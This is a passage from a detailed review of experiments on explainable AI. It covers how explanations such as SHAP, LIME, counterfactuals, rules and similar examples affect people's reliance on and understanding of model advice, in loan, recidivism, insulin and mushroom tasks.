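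Accuracy rose anyway because the model is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so almost anything that makes the officers follow it more often will raise accuracy. Even a persuasive image that contained no information about the model's decisions might have done so. If the bank cared only about accuracy, it could let the model decide alone and get 80 per cent.

### The two ratios in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then after seeing the model's advice. Half saw only the advice, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that LIME had identified as most influential. The explanations raised RAIR from about 30 to 39 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell from about 72 to 69 per cent,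 which could easily be chance (p = 0.54).

Final accuracy was 54 per cent without explanations and 56 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. But after the advice, people who saw explanations were about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than in their own first answers, while those who saw only the advice were about 1.6 points less accurate. Neither group did significantly better than people working alone, so there was no complementary performance.

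Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did not simply make people follow the model more often, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. But RSR did fall slightly, and the experiment could have missed a larger fall. A better test is whether explanations increase how often people follow right advice more than how often they follow wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test for explanations written in ordinary language. The explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. This pattern resembles the hotel-review result. However, the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p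 = 0.387), and the paper warns against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

Explanations can also make people rely on a model too little. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with a model's help. Explanations shown alongside confidence scores made participants better at keeping their correct answers when the model's advice was wrong, but less likely to accept its advice when it was right. Measuring only over-reliance would have made the explanations look like a success.

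### How often people rely, and how well they choose

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of over- and under-reliance can contradict each other. The officers with explanations, for example, get 76 per cent right when the model alone would get 80, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet in 18 of their 24 mistakes, their final answer matches the model's wrong advice, which researchers usually count as over-reliance.

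Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by measuring how often people rely on the model separately from how well they choose the cases. They define the reliance level as the probability of taking the model's answer when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ first answer)

This is 47.5 per cent for the officers without explanations and 80 per cent with them. Guo and colleagues then compare the officers with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the file, the officer's first answer and the model's prediction, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The comparison uses four scores, which are simply percentages of right answers if every right answer is worth the same:

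- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the model and never following it. For the loans it is 80.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the score of the ideal decision-maker. If the files contain enough information to show who is right in every disagreement, it is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90.
- *R*ᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the model exactly as often as the real people did.
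- *B* is the score of the real people, 71 without explanations and 76 with them.

The gap between the benchmark and what people achieved then splits into two losses, which Guo and colleagues express as fractions of Δ = *R* − *R*₀, the most that combining person and model could add:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

Without explanations, the officers switched 19 times. An ideal decision-maker with 19 switches would make them all in cases where the model is right and score 50 + 19 + 10 = 79. The officers lost 11 points by switching too seldom (the reliance loss) and 8 by switching in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). With explanations, they switched 32 times. An ideal decision-maker would make 30 of those switches correctly and the other 2 incorrectly, which gives 50 + 30 + 8 = 88. The reliance loss fell to 2 points, but the discrimination loss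 grew to 12. Dividing by Δ = 10, the reliance loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2 and the discrimination loss rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

In these terms, the explanations brought the officers close to the ideal amount of reliance, which was to follow the model in 75 per cent of disagreements, but made them worse at choosing when to follow it. Correcting the amount of reliance and correcting the choice of cases can require different remedies. An officer who underrates the model may only need to be told how accurate it has been, but one who follows it in the wrong cases needs information that distinguishes one case from another.

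The calculation depends heavily on the benchmark, which is hard to know. If every case is different, a program that has seen the outcomes can look up who was right each time, which no real person could match. Guo and colleagues treat that program's performance as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, let the ideal decision-maker see only the group, and check on held-out data that the groups are not too small to be reliable.

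The choice of benchmark can change whether officers appear to follow the model too much or too little. Suppose that nothing in the files indicates which of the 40 disagreements the model got wrong. The best policy is then to follow it in all of them, which gives 80 per cent, and the officers with explanations fall 4 points short because they follow it too little. Against the benchmark of 90, the same officers followed it slightly too often.

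Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments, mainly using the upper bound, and confirmed their own conclusions with the lower bound. In one experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from a model that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve performance because they made people over-rely on the model. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following the model on the wrong questions.

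The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews. The model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the participants' answers, so there was almost no room for complementary performance. People who learned the model's accuracy distinguished good from bad advice better than people who saw a heat map of influential words, although the two groups had similar reliance losses.

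In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. A yes-or-no measure of reliance can therefore miss some of what people learn from advice.

Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because a program computed it from the file and the prediction, which that person already has. Explanations can therefore help only people who use this information imperfectly. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show how the model's recommendations relate to the truth, instead of describing only the model's decision rule, as LIME and SHAP do.

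### Judging by the outcome, or by what the person could know

RAIR and RSR score each decision by how the case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is a poor standard. Its main example is two loan applications with identical entries, both of which the model predicts will be repaid. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the loan officer should have followed the model's advice on the first application and rejected it on the second, but nobody could have told the two applications apart.

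In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the model 99.999 per cent. If the person is unsure and follows the model on the one case it gets wrong, this is a mistake under outcome grading, although following the model was sensible. Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the model when, and only when, it can be expected to do better than they would.

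A loan officer who knows only the model's past accuracy can do no better than always follow it or never follow it. To do better, the officer needs to know something about the case or the advice. For instance, if the model's predictions of default are almost always right, the officer can accept them and spend the extra time on applicants predicted to repay. Fok and Weld think an explanation rarely improves these decisions unless it helps the officer check the model's answer.

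Their objection greatly affects how to read RSR. In the version of the loan example where the files give no clue to the model's errors, the best policy is to follow the model in every disagreement. This gives an RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, so an officer can have the lowest possible RSR with the highest achievable accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues accept that a perfect score on both ratios is probably unattainable in practice, since people can't detect random errors.

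Counting outcomes is still useful for comparing groups. If two groups judge the same cases, luck in the outcomes affects both equally, so a difference in RSR still shows that one group gave up more right answers. The ratios are much less useful for judging whether a single group did well. Strategy grading answers that question, but it requires an estimate of how likely the person and the model were to be right. The two versions of the loan example show how much that estimate matters.

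Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with a model that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Alone, Avery is 80 per cent accurate and Blake 50 per cent. Both follow the model exactly when they should, so their reliance is nearly perfect, but Avery gets 82 per cent right and Blake 55 per cent. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should mainly report how well person and model perform together. Reporting the two ratios as well seems useful, because in the example of the hundred loans accuracy rose while judgement disappeared.

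### Twenty-two studies without a common measure

Researchers have not settled on a measure. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and sorted them into three views. Ten take the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two take the "dominance" view, which measures whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

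These views can label the same decision differently. If an officer starts with the same wrong answer as the model and keeps it, this counts as over-reliance in the traditional view and as "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. For the loan officers without explanations, this changes the number of over-reliance cases from 14 to 4. In the dominance view, correcting a mistake after right advice is even labelled "beneficial over-reliance", although this is the desired behaviour.

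The measures vary just as much. Of the 22 studies, 16 report accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and only 8 under-reliance. Their conclusions are hard to compare because a study that measures only over-reliance can miss the rejection of good advice. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement across the field is probably cruder than in these 22.

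Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks). Nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working model. Twenty of the 22 also used the human-first procedure. The evidence on calibrated reliance therefore comes mainly from people who had little knowledge of the task and had to give an answer before seeing any advice. A loan officer may know the task well and may see the advice before deciding.

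### Why guesses and ratings are poor substitutes

Researchers can also ask people to predict the model's output or rate their trust in it, instead of observing their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested both methods with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its judgements with either four plates it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

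In the guessing task, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide. They were correct 64 per cent of the time with either explanation. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62 per cent preferred that version.

Another 102 people made the actual decision about the fat content, and the ratings reversed. Those who saw explanations now trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw ingredients gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who saw similar plates. Neither shortcut would have revealed this, because guessing showed no difference between the explanations and people put more trust in the AI with the explanation that exposed fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments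 and got the same main results.

They think the tasks differ because guessing forces people to study the explanation. Someone who is deciding about the food can ignore it, and people tend to avoid mental effort. In a follow-up, 11 people made the actual decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the guessing task. Speaking aloud may have made them think harder about the explanations. However, they were mostly graduate students taking part in person, so their preferences might have differed for other reasons.

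Other evidence suggests that ratings are a weak guide to behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people reported almost the same trust with and without explanations (4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although those who saw explanations corrected more of their errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it, so self-reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people know how often they follow advice, not whether they follow it in the right cases.

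Ratings are also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias.

Asking people to guess the model's output is a reasonable way to test whether they understand the model. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is a poor test of whether they notice the model's uncertainty. The paper suggests measuring this directly, for example by asking people whether a prediction is uncertain and comparing their answers with the model's actual uncertainty.

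### What a fair test needs

A fair test of explanations needs a comparison group that sees only the AI's recommendation. In the food experiment, people were right 46 per cent of the time without help, 68 per cent with the recommendation alone, and 74 per cent with the recommendation and an explanation. Without the recommendation-only group, the explanations would seem to have added 28 percentage points, when 22 of these came from the recommendation. That group had only 19 members, so the remaining 6 points are a rough estimate. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also used a recommendation-only group, and found no evidence that explanations based on features, examples or both improved any form of reliance.

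Another group should see the prediction with the model's confidence but no explanation. A confidence score takes a second to read, so an explanation that helps no more than the score is hardly worth the officer's time. Fok and Weld list experiments on judging sentiment, logical reasoning and image classification in which people with explanations outperformed both the model and people working alone. But so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed anything.

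Researchers also have to know and report how much of the advice is wrong. In the loan example, only 10 cases in 100 count towards RSR, so a participant who judged 20 applications would contribute about two such cases. Experimenters therefore often include more errors than the model normally makes. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right on 86 per cent of reviews, but they chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half. They gave participants a general idea of how the model worked but no accuracy figures.

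Adding model errors to a study can change whether explanations appear to help or harm accuracy. Suppose that the hundred loan cases included 20 where only the model is right and 20 where only the officers are right, instead of 30 and 10. If the officers had the same RAIR and RSR as before, explanations would lower their accuracy from 72 to 70 per cent, instead of raising it from 71 to 76. If a study reports both ratios, a bank can calculate the effect for its own mix of cases, provided that its officers would behave in the same way. They might not, because people who meet many errors may become more suspicious. The timing of errors could also matter, and Buçinca and colleagues placed them at the same six positions for every participant.

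Mistakes should cost the participants something. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed 5.83 euros, so someone who judged all 16 reviews correctly earned only 96 cents more than someone who got half of them wrong. This gives participants some incentive to think, but it is small compared with the cost of a bad loan. A bank's two kinds of mistake also differ in cost, since a default may lose far more money than refusing a good customer. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this by giving each outcome its own payoff, whereas all mistakes count equally in plain accuracy.

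Finally, researchers should preregister the test by publishing their hypotheses, main measures and planned analysis before they collect the data. Otherwise, with so many measures in use, they can easily find one that improved. From the same hundred loan cases, one researcher could accurately report higher accuracy and less under-reliance, while another could just as accurately report that officers gave up twice as many right answers. A preregistered plan for a study of calibrated reliance would include both RAIR and RSR, and a test of whether explanations raise the rate at which people follow right advice more than the rate at which they follow wrong advice.

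## Which method did best when several were tested side by side?

Comparing one explanation with none can show that the explanation helps, but a bank choosing a display also needs to know whether another would help more. To find out, researchers have to give several groups the same cases and the same model, and vary only the explanation. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) observe in *Evaluating XAI* that few studies do this even for rules and examples, two common kinds of explanation.

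### Four methods on a familiar and an unfamiliar subject

Wang and Yin ran the same experiment on two questions in 2021. In one, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

Each version had five groups. One saw the model's prediction alone, and the others saw it with feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours or counterfactuals. After a survey and a tutorial, everyone judged 32 cases, some where the model's confidence was high and some where it was low. For each case, participants gave an answer, saw the prediction and gave a final answer. At the end, they answered questions that tested how well they understood the model, and rated their own understanding.

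This design covers all three aims. The closing questions measure understanding, and the mix of high- and low-confidence predictions tests whether people recognise the model's uncertainty. Comparing the two answers to each case shows how much the advice changed people's answers. Wang and Yin sorted the results into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

In the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the aims than the other explanations. *Guided By AI* (2024), which reviews the experiment, reports that they made people aware of the model's uncertainty and helped them calibrate their trust. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, even on this familiar subject. This is surprising because people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, as counterfactuals do. In the forest cover task, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

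The 2022 article *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports three experiments and adds a more complex model. Even with that model, feature contributions met more of the aims on the familiar subject. This matters in practice because complex models most need explaining.

The ranking counts how many aims a method met, so a method that helped slightly with two aims would rank above one that helped greatly with a single aim. The comparison between subject areas covers only two, and they differ in more than familiarity, since one concerns people's behaviour and the other concerns land. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone who feels well informed about crime may know much less about it than an experienced loan officer knows about borrowers.

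### Counterfactuals against feature contributions

Ibrahim and colleagues also used a model that predicts reoffending, but counterfactuals did better on some measures and feature contributions on others. They trained the model on six facts about each defendant: age, previous convictions, two kinds of juvenile charge, the type of the current offence and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the model gave the one who reoffended the higher risk 68 per cent of the time, which is mediocre but comparable to COMPAS.

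The 559 participants were online workers in the United States. Each rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely 30 defendants were to commit another crime before trial. One group worked without the model, and another saw its risk score with no explanation. Two groups saw the score with three DiCE counterfactuals. In the "diverse" version any of the six facts could change, while in the "selective" version only age, previous convictions and the severity of the charge could. The last two groups saw the SHAP lists, one group in full and the other with only the top features.

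Ibrahim and colleagues scored each judgement as

1 − (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast as a probability and *o* is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 otherwise. An answer of 8 out of 10 therefore scores 0.96 if the person reoffends and 0.36 if not. The "gain" in the table below is the share of the distance between unaided people and the model alone that a group covered. "Yes" in the last two columns means that participants' ratings of the model's accuracy or fairness were significantly related to the accuracy or fairness they had actually met. Both could vary between participants because they judged different defendants.

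| What people saw with the defendant's profile | Average score | Gain | Ratings matched the model's accuracy | Ratings matched the model's fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 0.56 | No | No |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 | No | No |
| Score and complete SHAP lists | 0.76 | 0.54 | No | Yes |
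| Score and top SHAP features | 0.75 | 0.47 | No | No |

No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the risk score did on its own. The model alone scored 0.80, so every group would have done better by copying it. Someone who answered 5 for every defendant would have scored 0.75, because the squared error would always be 0.25. The gains imply that people without the model scored only about 0.71, so the model may have helped mainly by making people's guesses less confident.

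Counterfactuals look better when judged by how well people coped with the model's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues examined defendants whom the model rated high risk but who did not reoffend, and those it rated low risk but who did. On these cases, only the group shown diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than the group that saw the risk score alone. However, only the complete SHAP lists helped people judge the model's fairness.

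Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how much the model influenced each answer. If unaided people give a defendant 4 on average, the model gives 8 and a participant answers 7, the participant has moved three-quarters of the way from 4 to 8, so the influence is 0.75. In every group that saw the model's score, including the one without explanations, the model had more influence on participants for whom it was more accurate. People could therefore adjust to the model's accuracy in this way without seeing explanations.

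Participants had more complaints about the counterfactuals, and more specific ones. Some found them irrelevant because they showed how the model could have decided differently but not why it decided as it did. Others stopped reading them because the altered defendants were too unlike the real one, with very different ages, unrelated crimes or far more convictions. This mismatch arose partly because this version generated its examples at random, and a search for the closest counterfactual might have avoided it. A few participants used the counterfactuals well. One usually lowered the forecast when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower risk.

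Explanations were also associated with changes in how participants treated defendants of different races. Participants could see each defendant's race, which the model did not use. In all groups, they lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 with the risk score alone and 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be biased. One objected that defendants who differed only in race had received quite different risk scores, which is impossible because the model gives the same score to any two defendants with the same six entries. No explanation significantly reduced the racial difference in participants' own false alarms.

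Counterfactuals can score well on questionnaires even when the results don't show that they are useful. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared them with causal explanations, which name the cause of a prediction, and with a control group that saw only descriptions. The average trust score was 26.15 for counterfactuals, 20.21 for causal explanations and 23.12 for the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and causal explanations was significant. That difference may come mostly from causal explanations lowering trust, a possibility that would be easy to miss without the control group.

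A newer experiment casts more doubt on them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, feature importance and two kinds of counterfactual on a task in which people estimated a number. For the loan applicant with 3 missed payments, a point counterfactual gives one changed value, such as "3 years in the job", while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "3 years or more". The experiment did not confirm earlier findings that point counterfactuals improved understanding and trust. The paper recommends testing intervals in real applications and studying whether they suit some people better than others.

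### Rules against examples

An explanation can fail because the method misdescribes the model or because people make poor use of a correct description. Van der Waa and colleagues ruled out the first problem by writing the explanations themselves, for an imaginary system that followed fixed rules. The system advised people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The participants did not have diabetes but were asked to imagine that they did.

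One group saw rules that gave the system's thresholds. For instance, they might read that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Such a rule is close to a counterfactual. Another group saw two past situations similar to the current one, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A third group saw no explanation.

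The first experiment tested how well 45 people, 15 in each group, understood the system. They saw its advice in 18 situations, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones and said which of three factors would decide it. People who had seen rules named the decisive factor correctly significantly more often than either other group. But people given no explanation still named it correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, so much of the system's behaviour was probably obvious. Neither explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice itself.

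Rules also made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling had almost no relation to how well they predicted its advice (a correlation of −0.007). Several participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. Some wanted to know why a rule existed, which neither kind of explanation covered.

In the second experiment, another 45 people used a system that was right only two-thirds of the time. Its mistakes followed a pattern because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct dose was higher above 26 degrees, but the system advised a higher dose only above 31. During the first 18 cases, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so an attentive person could discover that the system's temperature threshold was too high. The rules even stated the faulty threshold.

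Rules and examples both made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The increase in following advice was clearer for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049), though the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.068). The result for rules is fragile because it excludes one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues report that this exclusion changed the outcome of the analysis.

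They had expected examples to be persuasive because examples show the system succeeding in the past. Both examples in this display showed the system giving correct advice, with no sign that it also made mistakes, so it is not surprising that people followed it more.

With 15 people in each group, an experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is around one standard deviation, which is very large. The small, non-significant gains in correct decisions could therefore just as easily be noise as a real benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

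### Similar photographs against heat maps

Examples did better in three experiments on mushroom picking, where a wrong decision could be fatal in real life. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes the experiments, for which a team of psychologists and computer scientists created an imaginary phone app called Forestly. A neural network identified mushrooms from photographs, and the app showed the most likely species, their probabilities and whether they were edible. Participants then decided whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The comparison group also saw the probabilities, so the experiments tested whether explanations helped beyond showing the model's confidence.

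*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, with 410 people. Half saw explanations that combined similar photographs with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's output. People who saw the explanations made more correct decisions and had better calibrated trust. A lesson on how the AI worked made no difference.

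The team repeated the test at an arts festival in Linz, Austria, where visitors hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. In the data from 328 visitors, explanations again led to more correct decisions, but some of the earlier results on self-reported trust did not reappear. Many visitors said they had looked mostly at the similar photographs and had trouble understanding the heat maps.

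This did not show which part of the explanation was responsible for the effect. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested Grad-CAM and nearest neighbours separately, along with a third method that linked regions of the image to concepts people use for mushrooms. The 501 participants received either no explanation or one of the three. Nearest neighbours, which showed people similar photographs, improved decisions the most. It is also the only one of the three that can be model-agnostic, since Grad-CAM and the concept method both examine the neural network itself. The experiment therefore does not show how nearest neighbours would compare with other model-agnostic methods, such as SHAP or counterfactuals.

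The benefit depended heavily on the case. Explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong prediction or accept a right one. If the app calls a mushroom edible but the "similar" photographs look nothing like it, the user has a reason to doubt the prediction and not pick the mushroom. The examples in the insulin experiments could never give people a reason to doubt a prediction. If the photographs match well but the prediction is still wrong, they could make the mistake more convincing.

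The researchers chose the mushrooms by looking through hundreds of predictions and explanations. They sorted the explanations into reassuring and worrying ones and included both in the experiment. This is a sensible way to study when explanations work, but the average benefit partly depends on which mushrooms they chose. If a real app's wrong predictions mostly came with reassuring photographs, nearest neighbours could rank lower, or even do harm.

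### Why the rankings differ

Some comparisons find no best method, as in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) point to inconsistent findings even for explanations with properties that researchers widely regard as human-friendly, such as being contrastive or selective. They examine how the setting, the way people think and individual differences combine to change an explanation's effect.

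The studies disagree partly because their tasks differed. An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if they have enough information to notice it. A mushroom's photograph often shows that the predicted species is wrong, and the insulin system made its mistakes in a regular pattern. Six facts about a defendant, however, are not enough to determine the outcome, so some of the model's mistakes are as unforeseeable as the default in Fok and Weld's pair of identical loan applications. A method that helps people with mushrooms but not with defendants may therefore be equally informative about the model in both tasks.

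Prior knowledge can also matter, but the experiments differ on its effect. Wang and Yin, who compared two different tasks, found more benefit on the subject that people felt they knew. Leichtmann and colleagues, who compared people with different levels of knowledge on a single task, found that knowledge of mushrooms had no effect on performance.

The type of data affects some methods more than others. Most people can compare two photographs at a glance, even if they could not describe the difference. In the experiment with food photographs, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients. For a loan application or a plot of forest, a similar example is a row of figures, and the reader has to work out which differences matter. Feature contributions suit such tables because each entry already has a name that people recognise. For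 a photograph, feature contributions appear as a heat map, which may show that the stem influenced the prediction but not what about the stem mattered.

The same method can be displayed in very different ways. *Ibrahim and colleagues'* SHAP lists gave the order of the features but not the size of their contributions. For the loan applicant, an officer would see missed payments and time in the job under "raises the risk" and the absence of high debt under "lowers the risk", but not that the missed payments counted four times as much as the debt. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which tests SHAP alongside examples, rules and counterfactuals in a loan task, uses an interactive bar chart, where the officer would see bars of +1.6, +1.0 and −0.4. A positive bar in this chart supports whatever the model predicted. If the model predicted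 repayment, a long time in the job would get a positive bar, although the lists would put it under "lowers the risk".

The amount of detail can matter nearly as much as the method. In the reoffending experiment, complete SHAP lists produced a gain 0.07 higher than shortened ones, and diverse counterfactuals beat selective ones by the same amount. Switching from counterfactuals to SHAP added 0.09, whether the display was full or short. These differences are rough, but they show how a full version of one method could beat a short version of another mainly because it gives more detail. More detail is not always better, though. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with too many factors made people rely too much on the system, while too few made them rely too much on themselves.

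Even within a single experiment, the ranking of methods can depend on which outcome is measured. Rules were best at helping people identify the factor behind the insulin advice, but examples had a stronger effect on whether people followed it. People's opinions of explanations can also mislead. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a test in which people matched scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought they helped. They were more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

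Finally, experiments with many comparisons produce some significant results by chance. Wang and Yin's 2021 design compared four explanations with no explanation, on three aims and in two subjects, which makes 24 comparisons. If none of the explanations had an effect, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about one comparison would be significant on average. The chance of at least one would be 71 per cent if the tests were independent. A stricter threshold reduces this risk, but more participants are then needed to detect a real effect.

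The same caution applies to the two "yes" entries in the table of reoffending results. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four tests on each of five groups, checking whether people could judge their own performance, the model's accuracy and the model's fairness, and whether they adjusted to its fairness. About one of these 20 tests would be significant by chance. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. An experiment would have to compare the diverse counterfactuals and SHAP groups directly to show that diverse counterfactuals help people judge accuracy better.

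Repeated results are more convincing. Feature contributions again had an advantage on a familiar subject when Wang and Yin used a more complex model, and combined explanations helped with mushroom picking both online and at the festival. There is no repeated result showing that diverse counterfactuals are better for catching a model's mistakes, or that examples persuade people more than rules do.

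## Which explanations help people understand the model?

The insulin experiment showed that people who feel they understand a model can't necessarily predict what it will do. Researchers measure felt understanding by asking people how clear an explanation is or how well they know the model. To measure tested understanding, they have to set a task with a right answer.

Ahn and colleagues asked laypeople to rate six styles of written explanation in scenarios such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. One style listed all the causes of the decision, and others compared the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, with their own past or with somebody else. Explanations that contrasted the decision with a different outcome were not generally rated the easiest to understand, and the ratings varied with the person and the setting. The participants only read scenarios and had no model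 whose behaviour they could try to predict, so the ratings can show which explanations people like, but not whether participants learned anything true from them.

### Four tests with right answers

A researcher could test the loan officer's understanding of the model in four ways:

- **A new case.** The officer reads a new file and predicts the model's output.
- **A changed case.** The officer sees a file and the model's prediction, and then predicts the output after a change, such as one fewer missed payment but high debt.
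- **The features that matter.** The officer names the entries that influenced the prediction most.
- **A flaw.** The officer has to notice that the model is wrong about a certain kind of applicant, such as a nurse who has just moved to a better job.

These tests are easy to design badly. An experienced officer can predict an accurate model's output by judging the loan correctly, without knowing anything about the model. An explanation of the case being tested may reveal the answer, since LIME displays often include the model's probability. Officers asked to name features may only need to copy a list from the screen. The experiment with food photographs also showed that people who predict a model's output well don't necessarily make good decisions with its advice.

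### Predictions before and after an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first two tests in a way that avoids most of these problems. Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some tried to predict the output of a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Others did the same for a network that used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The networks were right in more than 80 per cent of cases, but Hase and Bansal selected cases for the tests so that the networks were right in only half of them. A participant who always gave the true answer would therefore predict the network's output no better than chance.

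In the new-case test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 other cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. They never saw an explanation of a case they had to predict. In the changed-case test, they saw a case, its true answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They then predicted it again after seeing an explanation of the original case. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction.

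Two of the methods were LIME and anchors. A third, called "decision boundary", alters a case step by step until the prediction flips, much like a counterfactual. The prototype method shows a stored example that the case resembles. It requires a special neural network that classifies every case by comparing it with such examples, so it isn't a post-hoc method. The last display combined all four.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions before the explanations and the change in percentage points after them. The first two columns of figures and the last two split the same answers in different ways.

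| | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only the gains from LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and from prototypes on changed cases (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. Each method had only about four students per dataset, so most estimates could be off by 8 to 11 points in either direction, and a useful effect could easily have gone unnoticed. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may also account for part of the gains.

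LIME's advantage on income records is plausible. Every record has the same few fields, so a student who learns that one of them has a large weight can use this on the next record. This is harder with film reviews, because the next review will mostly contain different words.

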